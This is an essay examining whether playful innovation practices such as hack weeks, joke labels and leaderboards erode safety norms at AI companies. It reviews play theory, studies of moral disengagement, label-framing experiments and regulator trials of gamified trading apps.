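# Does a playful innovation culture weaken safety norms in AI development teams?

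## What is a playful innovation culture, and what would it mean for it to weaken safety norms?

In a playful innovation culture, an organisation encourages its technical staff to treat new projects as games, contests or experiments. Common examples are hackathons, leaderboards, joke project names, and labels such as "research preview" on products the public can already use. Armed forces have borrowed some of these habits for defence innovation units, which adopt commercial technology faster than ordinary procurement allows. Supporters say play helps people come up with better ideas. Critics worry that people who treat risky work as play will check it less carefully, and they worry most about companies that build AI, whose experiments can act on the world outside the laboratory.

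Suppose an AI company holds a hack week, five days in which engineers drop their normal duties and build whatever they like. One of them builds an agent to settle customers' billing complaints. An agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task step by step, operating other software as it goes. The company's test copy of the billing system is months out of date, so on Wednesday night she gives the agent her own password to the live system. Company rules require a second engineer and the security team to approve any program that can change customers' accounts, but she asks neither. The project's name is a pun, there is a prize for Friday's best demonstration, and she thinks of it as only hack week. Nothing goes wrong and she wins the prize, but a month later the agent still has her password.

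It's unclear whether the playfulness contributed, because she was also short of time and wanted the prize, and someone had neglected the test copy. An engineer under a grim deadline might have done the same without the pun.

### Play as a place with edges

The Dutch historian Johan Huizinga gave the classic account of play in *Homo Ludens* (1938). He wrote that all play happens inside a playground that people mark off beforehand, physically or only in the imagination. His examples, in a passage the Christian Science Monitor reprinted as *Johan Huizinga on finding order in the playground*, include the card table, the temple, the tennis court, the court of justice and the "magic circle". De Kesel notes in *Playthings of the Gods* that Huizinga used the phrase "magic circle" only a few times, as a metaphor, but it has become the usual name for the idea.

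The circle has its own rules. Huizinga says a special order applies inside it, and the smallest breach spoils the game. His most concise definition, highlighted in a modern rereading of *Homo Ludens*, adds that players accept the rules freely and are then absolutely bound by them. Hack week has rules of this kind: people can build anything, and they must show it on Friday. But nobody at the company had settled whether the ordinary rule about live systems still applied during hack week.

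At a San Francisco zoo in January 1952, the anthropologist Gregory Bateson watched two young monkeys make moves that resembled combat but were not combat. He concluded that they must be exchanging some signal that meant "this is play". In *Steps to an Ecology of Mind* (1972), he wrote that the playful nip denotes the bite but does not denote what the bite would denote. A play frame, in this sense, is a shared signal that what is happening is play, so that actions do not carry their usual meaning or consequences. Bateson compared it to a picture frame, which directs attention to what is inside and away from what is outside. Critics fear that a play frame will direct a team's attention away from the billing customers, who are outside it.

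Frames can also break down. Bateson's example is a peace ceremony in the Andaman Islands in which each side may strike the other. Sometimes someone mistakes a ritual blow for a real one, and the ceremony turns into a battle.

Animal play differs from the engineer's in a way that matters a good deal for software. Patrick Bateson (2014), in *Play, Playfulness, Creativity and Innovation*, observes that playing kittens bite softly and keep their claws in, an inhibition that very young kittens lack. The animals therefore change the act as well as its meaning, while the engineer changed only the meaning. A command that alters a customer's account does the same thing it would do in any other week, because the billing system cannot receive the signal that this is play.

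Warmelink (2011), in *Towards a Playful Organization Ideal-type*, calls this assumption "external inconsequence". Players agree that what they do will, by default, have little or no effect outside the game, but they can be wrong. The French play theorist Roger Caillois, whom Warmelink cites, held that an activity with outside consequences is no longer play. By that standard, the hack-week project stopped being play when the engineer typed in her password, though everyone in the room would still have called it play.

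### A mood, a scoring system, an event and a status

*Play at Work* (Petelczyc, Capezio and colleagues, 2018) reviewed research on play in the workplace and found little consensus about its effects. Part of the problem is that "play" covers several things, which could affect safety in different ways.

Patrick Bateson describes playfulness as a positive mood in which a person is more inclined to think and act spontaneously and flexibly. He adds that it does not always show in behaviour, and that people "play" competitive sports but rarely do so playfully. A playful mood might make it seem rude to raise a warning, but it might equally help an engineer imagine odd ways for the agent to fail.

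Gamification is the use of points, badges, leaderboards and other game elements in work that is not a game. Butler and Spoelstra (2024), in *Redemption Through Play*, stress that it leaves the task unchanged and runs indefinitely, whereas a workshop built around play suspends normal work for a while. If a company gives points for finished demonstrations and none for reviews, people may skip reviews even if they don't enjoy the scoring. Butler and Spoelstra also argue that absorbing play can dull critical reasoning even when people play purely for its own sake. Their examples are slot-machine gamblers in Las Vegas and Amazon warehouse workers, whose situations are quite different from that of engineers who choose their own projects. These examples illustrate the argument but do not measure the effect.

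A hackathon is an intensive event, usually one to three days long, in which teams build and present a prototype. A hack week is a longer version. Any effect these events have on safety may come more from the deadline and the audience at the end than from playfulness. Taking part is also not always a free choice. *Playing Up the Benefits of Play at Work*, from the Association for Psychological Science, lists differences in power among the things that set workplace play apart.

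Names such as "experiment", "prototype", "sandbox" or "research preview" mark work as provisional and may exempt it from ordinary rules, and they can remain for years after the work has stopped being fun. *Making, Breaking and Following Rules* (Kavanagh, 2013) documents an unusually frank use of such a label. In 1963 the organisation theorist James March, about to become the first dean of social sciences at the University of California's new Irvine campus, wrote to his vice chancellor that he wanted a "conspicuously experimental and innovative" division, in which established practice would carry the burden of proof. People who wanted to keep a procedure would then have to justify it, whereas normally the people who want to skip it have to justify doing so. A security reviewer who objected on that Wednesday night of hack week would likewise have had to justify her objection.

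An organisation has a playful culture when it values these things all year round. Warmelink sketched a fully playful culture from play theory and from management books about companies such as Google and Pixar. He gives it six values: contingency (staff welcome uncertainty and do without sharply defined goals), opportunism, equivalence, instructiveness, meritocracy and conviviality. This is an ideal type based on largely admiring literature, with no survey to support it. Equivalence is the most relevant value for safety norms because players treat each other as equals and resist any hierarchy from outside the game. This could embolden a junior engineer to challenge a star engineer, but it could also lead both of them to ignore the security team.

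### March's case for foolishness

In his 1971 essay "The Technology of Foolishness", March questioned three common assumptions about how people should make decisions. NYU Stern's *The Technology of Foolishness*, a short teaching summary, lists them as articles of faith: that purposes exist before action, that people must act consistently, and that calculating the likely effects of each option is the best way to decide. March thought these served people well most of the time. But people find out what they want partly by doing things, and anyone who acts only on goals they already hold will have trouble discovering better ones. So March wanted people and organisations to be able to act without a good reason. *Towards a Technology of Foolishness* (Jacobs and Statler, 2004) takes his qualification as its epigraph: "Not always. Not usually. But sometimes".

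His main example was play, which he defined as a "deliberate, temporary relaxation of rules" to explore what other rules might be possible. He added the condition that people must eventually either stop the playful behaviour or integrate it into reasoned action in a way that makes sense.

The invented engineer fails every part of this condition. The rule about live systems lapsed without anyone deciding to relax it, nobody restored it on Friday, and nobody later reviewed the agent and decided that it should have its password. A defender of playful cultures can therefore cite March and say that the fault was bad play. That reply is fair only if organisations usually do end the relaxation and review what came of it. If they routinely forget to, the condition has little practical effect.

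Some evidence supports the part of March's argument about creativity. *Play and Productivity*, an article in the *American Journal of Play*, cites a 1994 study by Glynn in which students became more creative when the experimenter merely framed a work task as play. Patrick Bateson adds that having new ideas and putting them to use require different mindsets, which is a reason to keep the two activities separate.

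How well the boundary holds seems to depend on what people are playing with. Jacobs and Statler describe a two-day workshop in February 2001 at which the strategy team of a European telecommunications company modelled their firm and its surroundings with more than 3,000 toy construction pieces, then tried out scenarios such as taking a key competitor off the table. Removing a toy harms nobody, but the play at Irvine involved real people. One of Kavanagh's interviewees recalled that members of the school shuffled the mailbox labels so that people got each other's post, and Kavanagh found personal distress as well as exhilaration. William Sharpe, who taught there and later won a Nobel Prize, used to call it a really interesting experiment in which "all the rats died". This is one small school in the 1960s, reconstructed largely from interviews decades later, and nothing in it was dangerous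 in the way that an AI agent with a live password is. It does show that calling a place a laboratory does not protect the people in it.

### What there is to weaken

A safety norm is a shared expectation about what people must check, report or refuse before risky work goes ahead. Writing down the two-approvals rule doesn't make it a norm unless the engineers expect one another to follow it. Safety culture is broader and consists of the habits, incentives and beliefs that determine how an organisation treats risk in practice.

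Risk perception is how likely and how serious the people doing the work think a harm is. Ethical scrutiny means deliberately asking who a piece of work could harm and whether anyone should do it. A security reviewer might confirm that the agent cannot corrupt an account but never ask whether a program should refuse refunds to people in debt. Scrutiny can fail through moral disengagement, in which people switch off their own moral standards, for example by giving a harmful act a harmless name.

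Normalization of deviance is the gradual acceptance of rule-breaking as normal because nothing has yet gone wrong. The engineer's success encourages it, because next year somebody will remember that she skipped the approvals and won. Psychological safety is the belief within a team that one can raise a doubt or admit a mistake without punishment. It concerns speech rather than hazards, and play might well increase it. A counterweight is a rule, role or procedure that restores scrutiny where a team's own habits weaken it, such as a billing system that rejects any program using a person's password.

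Weakening a safety norm means changing what people expect and do, whether or not an accident follows. Waiving approvals for work on a genuine test copy would not count, because the approvals protect nothing there.

### Four links in the claim

The claim that play weakens safety norms is really a chain of four claims, and it can break at any of them.

1. The play frame lowers the perceived stakes. The cleanest test gives two groups the same task with the same hazard, calls it play or an experiment for one group only, and asks both how likely and how serious a harm would be. Lower estimates under the playful wording would support the link. Equal estimates would count against it, even if the playful group took more chances, because accepting a risk is different from failing to see it. The hazard has to stay fixed, since a real sandbox does lower the stakes and people who notice this are making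 no mistake. Glynn's result shows that wording alone can change how people work, but it concerns creativity and says nothing about risk. Experiments on labels and humour come closer.

2. Lower perceived stakes reduce checking. Here the evidence has to be behaviour: reviews requested, tests run, doubts raised, projects refused. The link fails if people who think a job harmless check it anyway, and they may. Gregory Bateson distinguished the habit of automatically looking before crossing the street from the habit of carefully remembering to look, and preferred the automatic one. A check that has become automatic, or that software enforces, does not depend on how dangerous anyone feels the work to be. The link would also fail if play made people franker about their mistakes and so led to more checking.

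3. The effect outlasts the playful occasion. Two different things can persist. One is the product, like the agent with its password, and an investigator can trace it by following prototypes after the event to see whether anyone reviewed them before they went into use. The other is the habit, which would show up as more skipped approvals in ordinary months among teams that had been through many hack weeks. If behaviour snaps back on Monday and reviewers catch the leftovers, then March's condition holds and the harm is small. But this test assumes an occasion that ends. With a permanent leaderboard, or a product that stays a "preview" for years, there is no Monday.

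4. The effect remains after allowing for speed, money and competition. Playful companies are often also hurried and well-funded ones with rivals close behind, so a bare correlation between play and lapses proves little. The telling comparison is between teams with the same deadline and the same rewards, of which only some work under a play frame. If the sober teams cut the same corners, play is decoration. Records of what AI companies actually do will seldom offer so neat a contrast. There is a further complication, which is that pressure can work through play: a manager with no time for a review may call the product an experiment in order to avoid one. The hurry is then the cause and the label is the tool, though taking away the tool might still help. Moods are another matter. Patrick Bateson reports that play is usually the first activity to disappear when an animal is stressed, and that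 rats exposed to cat hair stopped playing at once and played less for several days. If people are at all similar, the most hard-pressed AI teams may have kept the vocabulary of play and lost the playfulness, in which case their lapses would be evidence about labels and deadlines and hardly any evidence about play.

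## Does calling something play change how people judge risk and duty?

In laboratory experiments, changing only a task's name sometimes makes people behave quite differently. This seems to be mostly because the name changes what they expect of one another, and there is little sign that it makes them misjudge danger. None of these experiments measured whether people skip safety checks when told they are playing, so the evidence on that central question is indirect.

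An engineer may neglect a hazard because she underestimates it, or because she judges it accurately but feels that guarding against it isn't her job this week. Research on thrill-seeking deals with how danger feels, while research on excuses, bluffing and jokes deals with duty.

### Why danger can be fun

The psychologist Michael Apter based reversal theory, a general theory of motivation, on the observation that the same person is serious at some moments and playful at others. People in the serious state act mainly to reach a goal, while people in the playful state act mainly for the sake of the activity and use goals to make it more interesting.

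Portell and Mullet (2014), in *Why Do People Enjoy Watching Natural Disasters and Human Violence on Television?*, explain how this switch changes the experience of danger. A threat raises a person's arousal. In the serious state, she is aware of what could go wrong and feels the arousal as anxiety. In the playful state, she has what Apter called a protective frame, a feeling of being cut off from any significant consequences, and she feels the same arousal as excitement. If the frame fails, the excitement abruptly turns into anxiety. The Kirkus review of Apter's 1992 book on the subject highlighted his comparison of the frame to the cage that contains the tiger.

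In this theory, people at play can recognize a danger but trust that they are protected from it. A zoo visitor can enjoy watching a tiger she knows is dangerous because she trusts the bars. After the hack-week engineer typed in her password, she was still relying on protections that were no longer there.

Portell and Mullet tested the idea on 153 students in Barcelona. The students ranked fifteen situations by how threatening each would be in real life, from being trapped in a lift during an earthquake to cycling through a quiet neighbourhood. They also ranked television programmes about the same situations by how interesting they would be. Most students preferred the programmes about frightening things, though a minority found even the programmes too stressful to enjoy. The favourite was a report on how people behave on drugs such as ecstasy. When the students rated the risk of each situation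 separately, they rated being drugged the riskiest. They could therefore enjoy watching a danger while still rating it as very risky, which counts against the assumption that fun lowers risk perception. But television viewers are actually safe, so the study doesn't show whether calling something play could produce the same feeling in someone who is in real danger.

*Why do people perform thrilling activities?* studied people on a thrill ride, an experience closer to real fear. Riders who had been more anxious beforehand were more excited afterwards, with a correlation of 0.79. A control group of 30 people who rested for two minutes instead showed no such link. This fits Apter's account, but relief at being back on the ground would also explain it.

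Apter said that people who hang-glide or race cars have a "confidence frame", a protective frame in which they know the danger is real but trust themselves to come through it. Males, Kerr and Hudson (2015), in *Elaborating the Mastery State and the Confidence Frame*, complain that he never made clear whether this is an emotion or a judgement, or why it works. They prefer to treat it as a product of the drive for mastery and control. They describe a hang-glider pilot whose confidence came from his skill, his trust in his equipment and his knowledge of safety procedures. Following procedure was part of what made flying enjoyable for him, so a protective frame can depend on safety checks as well as displace them. However, the pilot is the one who falls if he is wrong, whereas an engineer's mistakes affect customers.

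Reversal theory also poses a problem for critics of hackathons. Researchers, including Apter, have tried to put volunteers into the serious state by adding consequences, such as money for a good performance. By that reasoning, a valuable prize should have pushed the engineer out of the playful state. If she was careless anyway, the protective frame is the wrong explanation, and wanting to win is a better one.

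### Excuses, bluffs and jokes

The psychologist Albert Bandura based his theory of moral disengagement on the idea that people mostly keep to their own standards because they expect to feel bad if they break them. Disengagement prevents that feeling. People may tell themselves that what they are doing serves a good cause, compare it with something worse, pass the responsibility to a boss or spread it over a group, play down the harm, or blame the victim or see them as less than human. They may also give the act a harmless-sounding name, which Bandura called euphemistic labelling.

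Renaming an act can reduce self-reproach, which depends on how a person describes the act to herself. "I borrowed a login for the demo" is easier to live with than "I gave an unapproved program access to customers' accounts". Her estimate of the risk need not change. If this is how play weakens safety norms, a survey asking engineers how dangerous their projects are would not detect it.

Bandura often cited a 1975 experiment by Edward Diener and colleagues, in which adults behaved much more aggressively towards another person when the experimenters described the assault as a sport than when they called it aggression. This is about as close as the literature comes to testing the effect of calling a harmful act play. But a volunteer who hears that hitting someone is a game could reasonably suppose that the other person has agreed to play, and that the experimenter will step in before anyone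 gets hurt. Consent changes the nature of the act, which is why boxing is legal, but an engineer's customers have given no such consent.

Agreement is also central to the long argument over Albert Carr's article "Is Business Bluffing Ethical?", published in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1968. *A Critique of "Is Business Bluffing Ethical?"* (Kirkpatrick, 2002) summarises Carr's reasoning. Nobody calls a poker player a liar for bluffing, because the rules allow it. According to Carr, the rules of business are the law, and they allow bluffing too. An executive who exaggerates or conceals things within the law is therefore playing properly, and one who refuses to gives up an advantage. On this view, the ethics of private life apply at home, not in business.

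Kirkpatrick denies that business is a game, since its aim is to satisfy customers and nobody has to lose. He adds that if being legal made an act moral, the crimes that Nazi law permitted would have been moral. Sinnicks (2022) argues in *On the Analogy Between Business and Sport* that harms people risk voluntarily, as poker players do, differ in kind from harms they risk involuntarily, and this is the objection that matters most for technology.

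Carr's defenders can fall back on a weaker claim, that people needn't consent to being bluffed if they knowingly took a risk that it was fair to impose. Someone who joins a poker game while loudly refusing to consent to bluffing still can't fairly object when another player bluffs him, because he knew that poker players bluff. This may cover a professional negotiator, who expects the other side to hide its best price, but it doesn't cover someone with a billing complaint who has no idea that the company is holding a hack week.

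One of Carr's examples suggests how game language and commercial pressure can work together. A sales representative gives money to a political candidate he doesn't support, because a client who provides almost half his sales favors that candidate. Carr treats this as strategy in the business game, while Kirkpatrick calls it cowardice. Either way, the man is afraid of losing the account, and describing his decision as a move in a game makes giving in sound like skill.

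Jokes may weaken people's sense of duty by a different route. Peter McGraw and Caleb Warren argue that people find something funny when it seems wrong and all right at the same time. If so, anyone who laughs along with a joke about skipping a security review has partly accepted that skipping it was all right. McGraw, Schiro and Fernbach applied a related idea to persuasion in *Not a Problem* (2015), and reported that a humorous appeal can make the problem it addresses seem less pressing. This is probably the closest that research on humour comes to risk perception, though the audience for a public message knows much less about the hazard than an engineer knows about her own program.

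In the field studies in *The Mixed Blessing of Leader Sense of Humor* (Yam and colleagues, 2018), employees with more humorous leaders were more likely to think that breaking norms was acceptable at work, and those who thought so reported more deviant behaviour. The link was stronger where the leader's humour was aggressive. Humorous leaders also had better relations with their staff, who were more engaged in their work. These are correlations, and a boss who mocks people may run a slack team for other reasons. Surveys of workplace deviance also tend to ask about things like long breaks and rudeness, which may not predict whether someone is careless with passwords.

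### What happens when only the name changes

Glynn's finding that students were more creative when the experimenter presented a task as play is still the most direct evidence that the word can change how people work. Most other label experiments use small games about money, and the best known is *The Name of the Game* (Liberman, Samuels and Ross, 2004). Participants played the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players chooses whether to cooperate. Each does better by refusing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both refuse. Some pairs heard it called the "Community Game" and others the "Wall Street Game", but the payoffs were the same.

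Among 48 people who played seven rounds, the proportion of cooperative choices was 34.6 percentage points higher under the community name. Liberman and colleagues also ran the experiment with Israeli pilots and their instructors. People asked to predict how particular players would behave did so poorly. A player's reputation did not distinguish cooperators from defectors, and the name mattered far more than the forecasters had expected. A manager might be making the same mistake by assuming that a careful engineer will be careful whatever the week is called.

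Later studies found smaller effects, and some found none. *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (2023) collects eleven label experiments. Five of them compare a community name with a financial one and report the size of the difference. These are by Liberman and colleagues; Brandts and Schwieren (2009); Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (*Social framing effects*, 2012); De Haan and Van Veldhuizen (2015); and Columbus and colleagues (2020).

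| Experiment | People | Players and rounds | Extra cooperation under the community name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberman and colleagues | 48 | 2 players, 7 rounds | +34.6 points |
| Brandts and Schwieren | 93 | 4 players, 1 round | −0.5 points |
| Ellingsen and colleagues | 448 | 2 players, 1 round | +18.5 points |
| De Haan and Van Veldhuizen | 52 | 2 players, 1 round | −8.9 points |
| Columbus and colleagues | 204 | 2 players, 1 round | +10.7 points |

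The largest effect comes from the smallest sample. The two biggest studies both found that the community name helped, so the effect is probably real, but likely a good deal weaker than the famous result.

Ellingsen and colleagues also tried to find out why a game's name affects how people play. If the word "community" made people want to be kind, it should do so whether or not they had to guess what the other player would do. But the effect disappeared when the players took turns, and again when only one of them controlled his own move. Ellingsen and colleagues concluded that a name works as a coordination device, which people use to guess what the other player will do and then act accordingly.

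Safety norms also depend on what people expect others to do. Checking a program for security holes takes up an engineer's evening, while the whole company shares the benefit. If the words "hack week" lead her to expect that nobody else is asking for approvals, she may well stop asking too. The norm would then weaken even though nobody's estimate of the danger had changed. No one has tested this on engineers, but it is the most plausible way to apply the label experiments to an AI company.

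The new experiment in *Accounting for preferences and beliefs* suggests that such an effect might take time to appear. At ETH Zurich, 188 people played a public goods game in groups of four. Each had 20 points and could put any number of them into a shared pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally, so each point a player put in returned 0.4 points to that player and 1.6 to the group as a whole. They called the game Community, Wall Street, Environment or "Game".

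In a single round, average contributions were between 10.5 and 11.9 points under all four names for the game, and the differences were not statistically significant. Over ten rounds, contributions started at similar levels but diverged, averaging 11.2 points under the Community name and 7.4 under Wall Street. Most of the gap came from people who had been generous in an earlier task, who kept giving under the Community name but gave up under Wall Street. If engineers behave similarly, a loose culture might do the most damage to the habits of conscientious engineers, and a single hack week would be unlikely to reveal it.

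That result is less certain than its significance tests suggest. Each name was used in only two sessions, and players in a session were repeatedly regrouped with one another and saw the results. One unusually generous session could have produced much of the difference.

People also supply their own frames. In *Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects*, Eriksson and Strimling (2014) described an unnamed public goods game, played with imaginary money, to 193 online volunteers. About 61% said it clearly reminded them of teamwork, and they said they would contribute an average of 56 of their 100 units, compared with 45 for everyone else. Another 90 volunteers offered 57 units if the game was called the "Teamwork Game" and 41 if it was called the "Paying Taxes Game". The gap shrank to under 9 points, and narrowly missed statistical significance, in a follow-up where each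 of 528 people had a one-in-ten chance of being paid their earnings in real money.

The same name can push two groups in opposite directions. Eriksson and Strimling describe an experiment in which the phrase "community experiment" raised contributions among Swiss participants and lowered them among Germans, apparently because the German word for community has worse associations in Germany. "Play" probably also means different things to different groups. A product engineer may take playing with a new agent to mean seeing what it can do, while a security engineer may take it to mean trying to break it.

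### The label was a game every time

A more basic problem with using these studies against playful cultures is that they compare one institution with another, so they can't show what happens when people hear that something is a game or an experiment rather than ordinary work. Players in both the Wall Street and Community conditions heard that they were in a game, and at ETH Zurich even the neutral version was called "Game". The Swiss and German participants were all in an "experiment", with or without the word "community" in front. The studies also measure generosity with small sums, which is only loosely related to carefulness.

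Experiments on cheating are slightly more relevant to duty, but framing effects in them have replicated poorly. In 2014 Cohn and colleagues reported that bankers who had thought about their profession were more dishonest than bankers who had thought about leisure. Rahwan and colleagues repeated the experiment with several groups of bankers in 2019 and did not find the effect, though they suggested that banking norms may differ between countries.

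*Investigating Dishonesty* (2021), from the University of St. Gallen, reports an experiment with 135 students. Half looked up the second decimal place of a stock market index at a given moment, and the others looked up a random number from 0 to 9. Each student reported the digit and received that many Swiss francs, and nobody could check individual answers. High numbers turned up more often than chance would predict, so some students were lying, but the stock market group lied no more than the other. Another 95 people guessed how the students had behaved, and they also expected no difference between the groups. This fits Ellingsen and colleagues' explanation, under which a frame should not change people's behaviour if it doesn't change their expectations.

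*The effect of gain and loss framing on cheating* (Zeif and Yechiam, 2025) found that people cheated about as much to gain money as to avoid losing it. Several earlier experiments had supported the well-known claim that people cheat more to avoid a loss, and there was a respectable theory to explain it. The paper reports seven studies with 3,803 online workers. In one, people pressed the random-number button on a calculator and reported the results, which set their pay. People did cheat across the studies, but whether the money counted as a gain or a loss made practically no difference, with an overall effect of 0.004 standard deviations.

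Neither experiment used a play frame, so neither refutes the claim about play. But they give a reason to distrust small studies that find a change of wording makes people behave badly. Zeif and Yechiam calculated that they needed about 400 people to have a good chance of detecting a small-to-medium effect in a single study. By that standard, the 135 students in St. Gallen were too few to rule out such an effect, and 48 people were far too few to measure one precisely.

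Francesca Gino's experiments linking creativity with dishonesty can't answer this question. *Psychological Science* retracted one of the papers, *Evil Genius?*, in 2023 because of problems with its data, and relying on the others without independent replication would be unwise. The experiments are also about creativity rather than play, and people can be creative in serious settings.

The stakes in all these studies are also tiny. A dishonest student in St. Gallen could gain at most nine francs, at the expense of a research budget. She was anonymous, would never meet the person who lost out, and finished the session in about nine minutes. An engineer at an AI company could lose her career and reputation, and her colleagues may find out what she did, which should make her more careful than the student. But she may also gain far more from a successful launch, and she can do harm on a scale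 that no ethics committee would allow in an experiment. It's hard to say whether these differences would make her more or less careful overall.

### Toy guns in the meeting room

*Play and Productivity* describes the experiment whose participants most resemble an AI team. Samuel West, Eva Hoff and Ingegerd Carlsson studied 164 people in 18 real meetings at a conference centre. More than half worked for large international IT companies, and some were in software development. At the coffee break halfway through, the researchers put fruit and dark chocolate on the table in five meetings and one of four play cues in the other thirteen. The cues were children's sweets, foam-dart guns, stick-on moustaches, and instructions for a game in which people threw up their hands and shouted "life is fantastic" whenever they caught someone touching their face.

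Participants filled in the same short questionnaire before the break and at the end. In the meetings with play cues, the median playfulness score rose from 8 to 10 out of 14, a moderate effect. Their rating of the meeting as open and collaborative rose by one point out of 35, and their rating of its productivity rose by one point out of 7. None of the three changed significantly in the control meetings.

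So cheap props can make professionals feel more playful, at least for an hour or two. The other findings are weaker than they look. West and colleagues tested for change within each group but did not directly compare the changes between groups. With only 41 people in the control meetings, the study could easily have missed a modest rise in that group. People in the same meeting also affect one another's mood, so 164 people in 18 meetings provide less information than 164 separate people would. Participants also rated their own productivity, on a single scale, just after firing foam darts at their colleagues.

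The questionnaire had no items on mistakes, warnings or risk, so a team that became livelier would have scored just as well even if it had missed a hazard. The researchers could easily test for this by giving each meeting a project plan with a serious flaw hidden in it, then counting how many groups found the flaw and how many people mentioned it aloud.

The wider literature on play at work has much the same gap. The studies West and colleagues survey cover creativity, motivation, collaboration and productivity, and few are experiments. The objection they take most seriously is managers' belief that play wastes time. The lack of agreement Petelczyc and colleagues found in their review is therefore mostly about whether play does any good, and it provides little evidence on whether play does harm.

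Some of the benefits in that literature could also have drawbacks. In earlier interviews with consultants who use play in companies, West, Hoff and Carlsson found that play encourages "an attitude of nonjudgment" among team members, which makes them more willing to offer odd ideas. The same attitude could make people less willing to point out a security hole in a colleague's demonstration, because that means judging the colleague's work. West and colleagues decided against using an existing questionnaire that covered psychological safety because it asked about meetings in general, not the one that had just taken place.

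## Do points and leaderboards make people take more risks?

Points and leaderboards give people a new goal, unlike other kinds of office play such as foam-dart guns. People do more of whatever earns points, even when the points are worth almost nothing, so whether they take more risks depends largely on what the organisation awards points for. The best evidence comes from experiments in which members of the public traded pretend shares, so applying it to AI engineers takes some guesswork.

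### How a score replaces a purpose

The company in the hack-week example might start giving engineers ten points for each working demonstration all year and display the totals by the lifts. Managers want useful tools, and a working demonstration is a reasonable sign of one. But an engineer who spends two days discovering that her agent refunds the wrong customers would earn nothing for that work, while a colleague with two flimsy demonstrations would earn twenty points. After a few months, she may start to judge her weeks by the points she earned.

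Value capture, as the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen defines it in *Value Capture* (2024), happens when someone with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number, and the simplified version comes to dominate her reasoning. His examples include step counts, retweets, citation rates and grade point averages. Nguyen grants that a person who adopts her Fitbit's scores as her own values gets benefits such as clear feedback and the motivation of competing on a well-defined scale. But she gives up detailed control over what she cares about.

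Using a number doesn't always lead to value capture. Nguyen excludes cases in which people choose a measure as a rough guide, monitor it and adapt it to their fuller values. An engineer who enjoys the leaderboard but ignores it when a customer might get hurt hasn't had her values captured. Ignoring it is harder than it sounds, because numbers are easy to defend to other people. At a performance review, she could report building nine demonstrations without explanation, but she would have to explain a decision not to build one.

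Goodhart's law is an older warning about measures, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about monetary policy in 1975. People usually quote it as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The law describes how a measure becomes unreliable, whereas value capture is a change in what a person cares about. An engineer who thinks the points are silly may still pad her total to please her manager, which makes the points a worse measure but doesn't change her values. A better measure would deal with the padding, but it might not help someone who has stopped asking what the demonstrations are for.

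### Trading for a fraction of a cent

Financial regulators have run most of the relevant experiments, because they worry that trading apps use game features to make customers trade too much. The Ontario Securities Commission's *Digital Engagement Practices in Retail Investing* (2022) reports a trial in which 2,430 Canadians traded six invented stocks over seven simulated weeks, with $10,000 each in pretend money. They earned about $1 in real money, plus up to $1.70 depending on how well their portfolio did, so they had a reason to trade thoughtfully. One group also received 100 points for every purchase or sale. 1,200 points were worth one cent, so even someone who traded every stock every week could make only about eight cents from points.

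People in the control group made an average of 18.4 trades. Those who got points made about seven more, or 39%. Showing another group a list of the most-traded stocks didn't make them trade more often, but it steered them towards the stocks on the list.

The points had a striking effect, but it isn't evidence of greater risk-taking. The points group spread their money across the stocks about as evenly as the control group did and finished with almost the same amount. The researchers had deliberately chosen stocks with similar risks, so people had little chance to pick riskier ones. Trading was also free. The concern about harm comes from earlier studies, in which real investors who traded more tended to earn less.

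*Digital engagement practices* (Gathergood, Gilchrist and colleagues, 2024) reports a harder test, run for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority. The 9,140 participants started with 10,000 experimental pounds, worth 50p in real money, and divided it among nine investments of low, medium or high risk. For the next five minutes, they could either trade or copy out short codes for a penny each. This time, every trade cost 2% of its value, and prices moved unpredictably around a fixed growth rate, so the best plan was to copy codes and not trade.

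People in the control group made an average of 13.6 trades. In the points group, each purchase brought a 70% chance of winning 1,000 points, and people with more points had a better chance of winning a £10 prize. The draw was worth about a tenth of a penny to each participant, yet this group traded 12% more than the control group. A leaderboard of the traders with the highest returns had no statistically significant effect on the number of trades. People who saw it bought 6% more shares, but the researchers had not planned that comparison.

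This time people could easily take more risk, but none of the features made portfolios significantly riskier by the end. The prize draw did raise the riskiest investments' share of trades by two percentage points, from 36% in the control group. People seem to have moved in and out of risky shares more often without ending up with more of them. Pop-up notifications about price movements, which aren't especially playful, also raised the risky share of trades, by 3.5 percentage points, and increased the number of trades by 11%.

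Gathergood and colleagues also counted how often people opened the information on each investment's risk and past performance, which is the closest any of these trials came to measuring a safety check. Neither the points nor the leaderboard changed this count significantly. However, people with points traded more, so they may have checked slightly less per trade.

In the follow-up trial for the Ontario Securities Commission's *Gamification Revisited*, which had 3,509 participants, people who saw themselves ranked by weekly returns made 14% fewer trades than the control group. The researchers had expected the leaderboard to make people trade more. Those near the top and bottom traded less, while those in the middle traded more. Perhaps the leaders wanted to protect their rank and those at the bottom gave up, but the researchers looked for this pattern only after getting the surprising result.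 They also couldn't tell whether the leaderboard tempted people into riskier stocks, because the stocks were again very similar.

In 2026 the Ontario regulator tried using game features to make people more careful. More than 4,000 participants divided a pretend $10,000 among eight stocks, and the platform encouraged them to diversify, which limits an investor's losses if one stock collapses. Some saw a live diversification score out of 100. Others set goals, earned badges or compared their scores on a leaderboard. According to GetSmarterAboutMoney.ca, the regulator's website for investors, all four techniques raised diversification, by 3.5% to 4.5%.

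| Trial | Game feature | What it rewarded | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ontario, 2022 | Points | Any trade | 39% more trades |
| UK, 2024 | Points and a prize draw | Purchases | 12% more trades |
| UK, 2024 | Leaderboard | High returns | No significant change in the number of trades |
| Ontario follow-up | Leaderboard | High weekly returns | 14% fewer trades |
| Ontario, 2026 | Score, goals, badges or leaderboard | Diversification | 3.5–4.5% more diversification |

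People who get points for trading can raise their total immediately by trading again. The way to move up a leaderboard of returns is much less obvious, which may be why those leaderboards had such unpredictable effects. The modest gain in diversification doesn't show that scores are worse at encouraging care than at encouraging activity, because trading again is easy and people in the 2022 trial were already fairly well diversified without encouragement.

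Gathergood and colleagues cite a French experiment by Broihanne (2023) that tested badges separately from confetti and encouraging messages. Worthless badges for holding a risky portfolio could lead people to take more risk, and badges for a safe one could lead them to take less. The confetti and messages had no effect on risk-taking. Another experiment they cite, by Chapkovski, Khapko and Zoican, found that celebratory messages and badges together raised trading volume by about 5%, so the messages alone may not explain the increase. This evidence suggests that counting launches at an AI company would be more likely to encourage risk-taking than celebrating them.

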